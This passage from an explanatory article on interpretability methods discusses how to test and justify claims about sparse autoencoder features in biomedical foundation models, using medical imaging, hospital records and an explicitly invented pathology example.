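With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is 0.6. A negative score suggests that the head belongs in another group. On five language tasks, random groups averaged −0.28 to −0.18, while groups proposed by human experts averaged 0.02 to 0.21. The AI system's groups scored higher than random groups but usually lower than the experts' groups.

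This test can support the claim that several components do similar work, but not a claim about what that work is. Two heads that barely influence the output will also look interchangeable, whatever they do, because swapping them changes almost nothing. Researchers should therefore first check that removing each head affects the output.

Haklay and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and tested it only on attention heads in language models. It would be fairly straightforward to repeat it on Geneformer's 324 heads, with predicted genes as the output. Autoencoder features would need a different procedure, such as swapping the directions of two features and measuring the change in the output.

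### Usefulness for a task

Features can also be useful without names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a foundation model trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one. They then tested how well a few features could replace the whole embedding in classifying anatomy.

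With BiomedParse, ten features kept 87.8% of the full embedding's AUROC. This percentage is inflated, because guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, would keep 55%. The last column of the table subtracts that 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Share of full AUROC | Share of gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BiomedParse embedding | 0.907 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten features | 0.80 | 88% | 73% |
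| Features from a model with random weights | 0.61–0.65 | 67–72% | 26–37% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 55% | 0% |

Keeping 73% of the gain with ten features is still a good result. Wesp and colleagues tested on scans from three institutions left out of training. With DINOv3, ten features kept 82.4% of the AUROC, or about 61% of the gain.

The random-weight model shows that the result depends on the foundation model's training. It also shows again that good reconstruction proves little, because autoencoders rebuilt up to 91.5% of the variation in its meaningless embeddings. But Wesp and colleagues did not compare the trained autoencoder with one that had random parts or with the ten best raw dimensions, so we cannot tell how much it contributed. The scans show only normal anatomy, so the result may not hold for diagnosing disease.

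This test requires an outcome to predict but no labels for the features, and the outcome can leak into the data. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from patients' records. With the complete record of an intensive-care stay, autoencoder features reached an AUROC of 0.997, partly because events near the end, such as the withdrawal of treatment, reveal the outcome. With only the first 48 hours, they reached 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the full embedding and 0.864 for counting the entries in the record. Features can therefore predict very well for reasons unrelated to biology, and they can also lose information that a much simpler method keeps.

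### What researchers may claim about an unnamed feature

Imagine a pathology model that predicts from a slide whether lung cancer will return. Its autoencoder has 3,072 features, and one of them, feature 1204, matches no known cell type or tissue pattern. The researchers have these invented results:

- A matching feature appears in 19 of 20 further training runs.
- Removing feature 1204 lowers the predicted risk by 0.12 on average over 300 patients.
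- No feature from five autoencoders with random encoders lowers it by more than 0.04.
- Removing any of 99 features that fire about as often and as strongly lowers it by at most 0.05.

The comparison with matched features matters because removing almost any features can change a prediction. Sainsbury and colleagues turned down features that respond to high INR, a measure of slow blood clotting, to see whether their model would predict a weaker effect of the blood thinner warfarin. The predicted effect fell by 0.140, 2.5 times the average drop for random sets of features. But one of the random sets lowered it by about as much, so the result was not significant.

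With 99 controls, the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.01, and about 31 of 3,072 features would reach it by chance. If the researchers chose feature 1204 because it had the largest effect, they need to measure that effect again in other patients.

If the effect holds up, researchers may claim that autoencoders trained this way on these slides repeatedly find the feature, and that removing it lowers the model's predicted risk more than removing comparable or random features does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about its effect under the tested conditions, but does not show that researchers have found the model's mechanism or that the effect will be the same elsewhere.

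The researchers cannot yet claim that the feature represents a biological process, or that this process makes cancer return. A group of immune cells, tumour tissue short of oxygen, or a darker stain at a hospital that treats more advanced cancers could produce all four results. Different measurements would separate these explanations.

| Possible meaning | Measurement | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
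| Darker stain | Stain neighbouring sections by a different protocol | Activation changes although the tissue is nearly the same |
| Immune cells | Measure RNA markers on the same section | The markers rise with activation within each hospital |
| Lack of oxygen | Stain for CA9, a protein that many tumour cells make when oxygen is low | CA9 is high where the feature fires and low in similar patches where it does not |

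The patches should cover the whole range of activation, and whoever reads the stains should not know which patches activated the feature. If the CA9 result holds in new patients and the other two explanations fail, the researchers could say that the feature tracks a marker of low oxygen. To test whether low oxygen itself raises the activation, they could keep matched pieces of tumour tissue at normal and low oxygen, prepare slides from both, and run them through the model.

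Following a new group of patients over time can show whether the feature predicts which cancers return, even after accounting for tumour stage. If it does, it is useful for prognosis even if no one knows what it represents. For a protein feature, the equivalent experiment would be to mutate the amino acids where it fires and, separately, equally conserved ones where it does not, then compare how much function the protein loses in each case.
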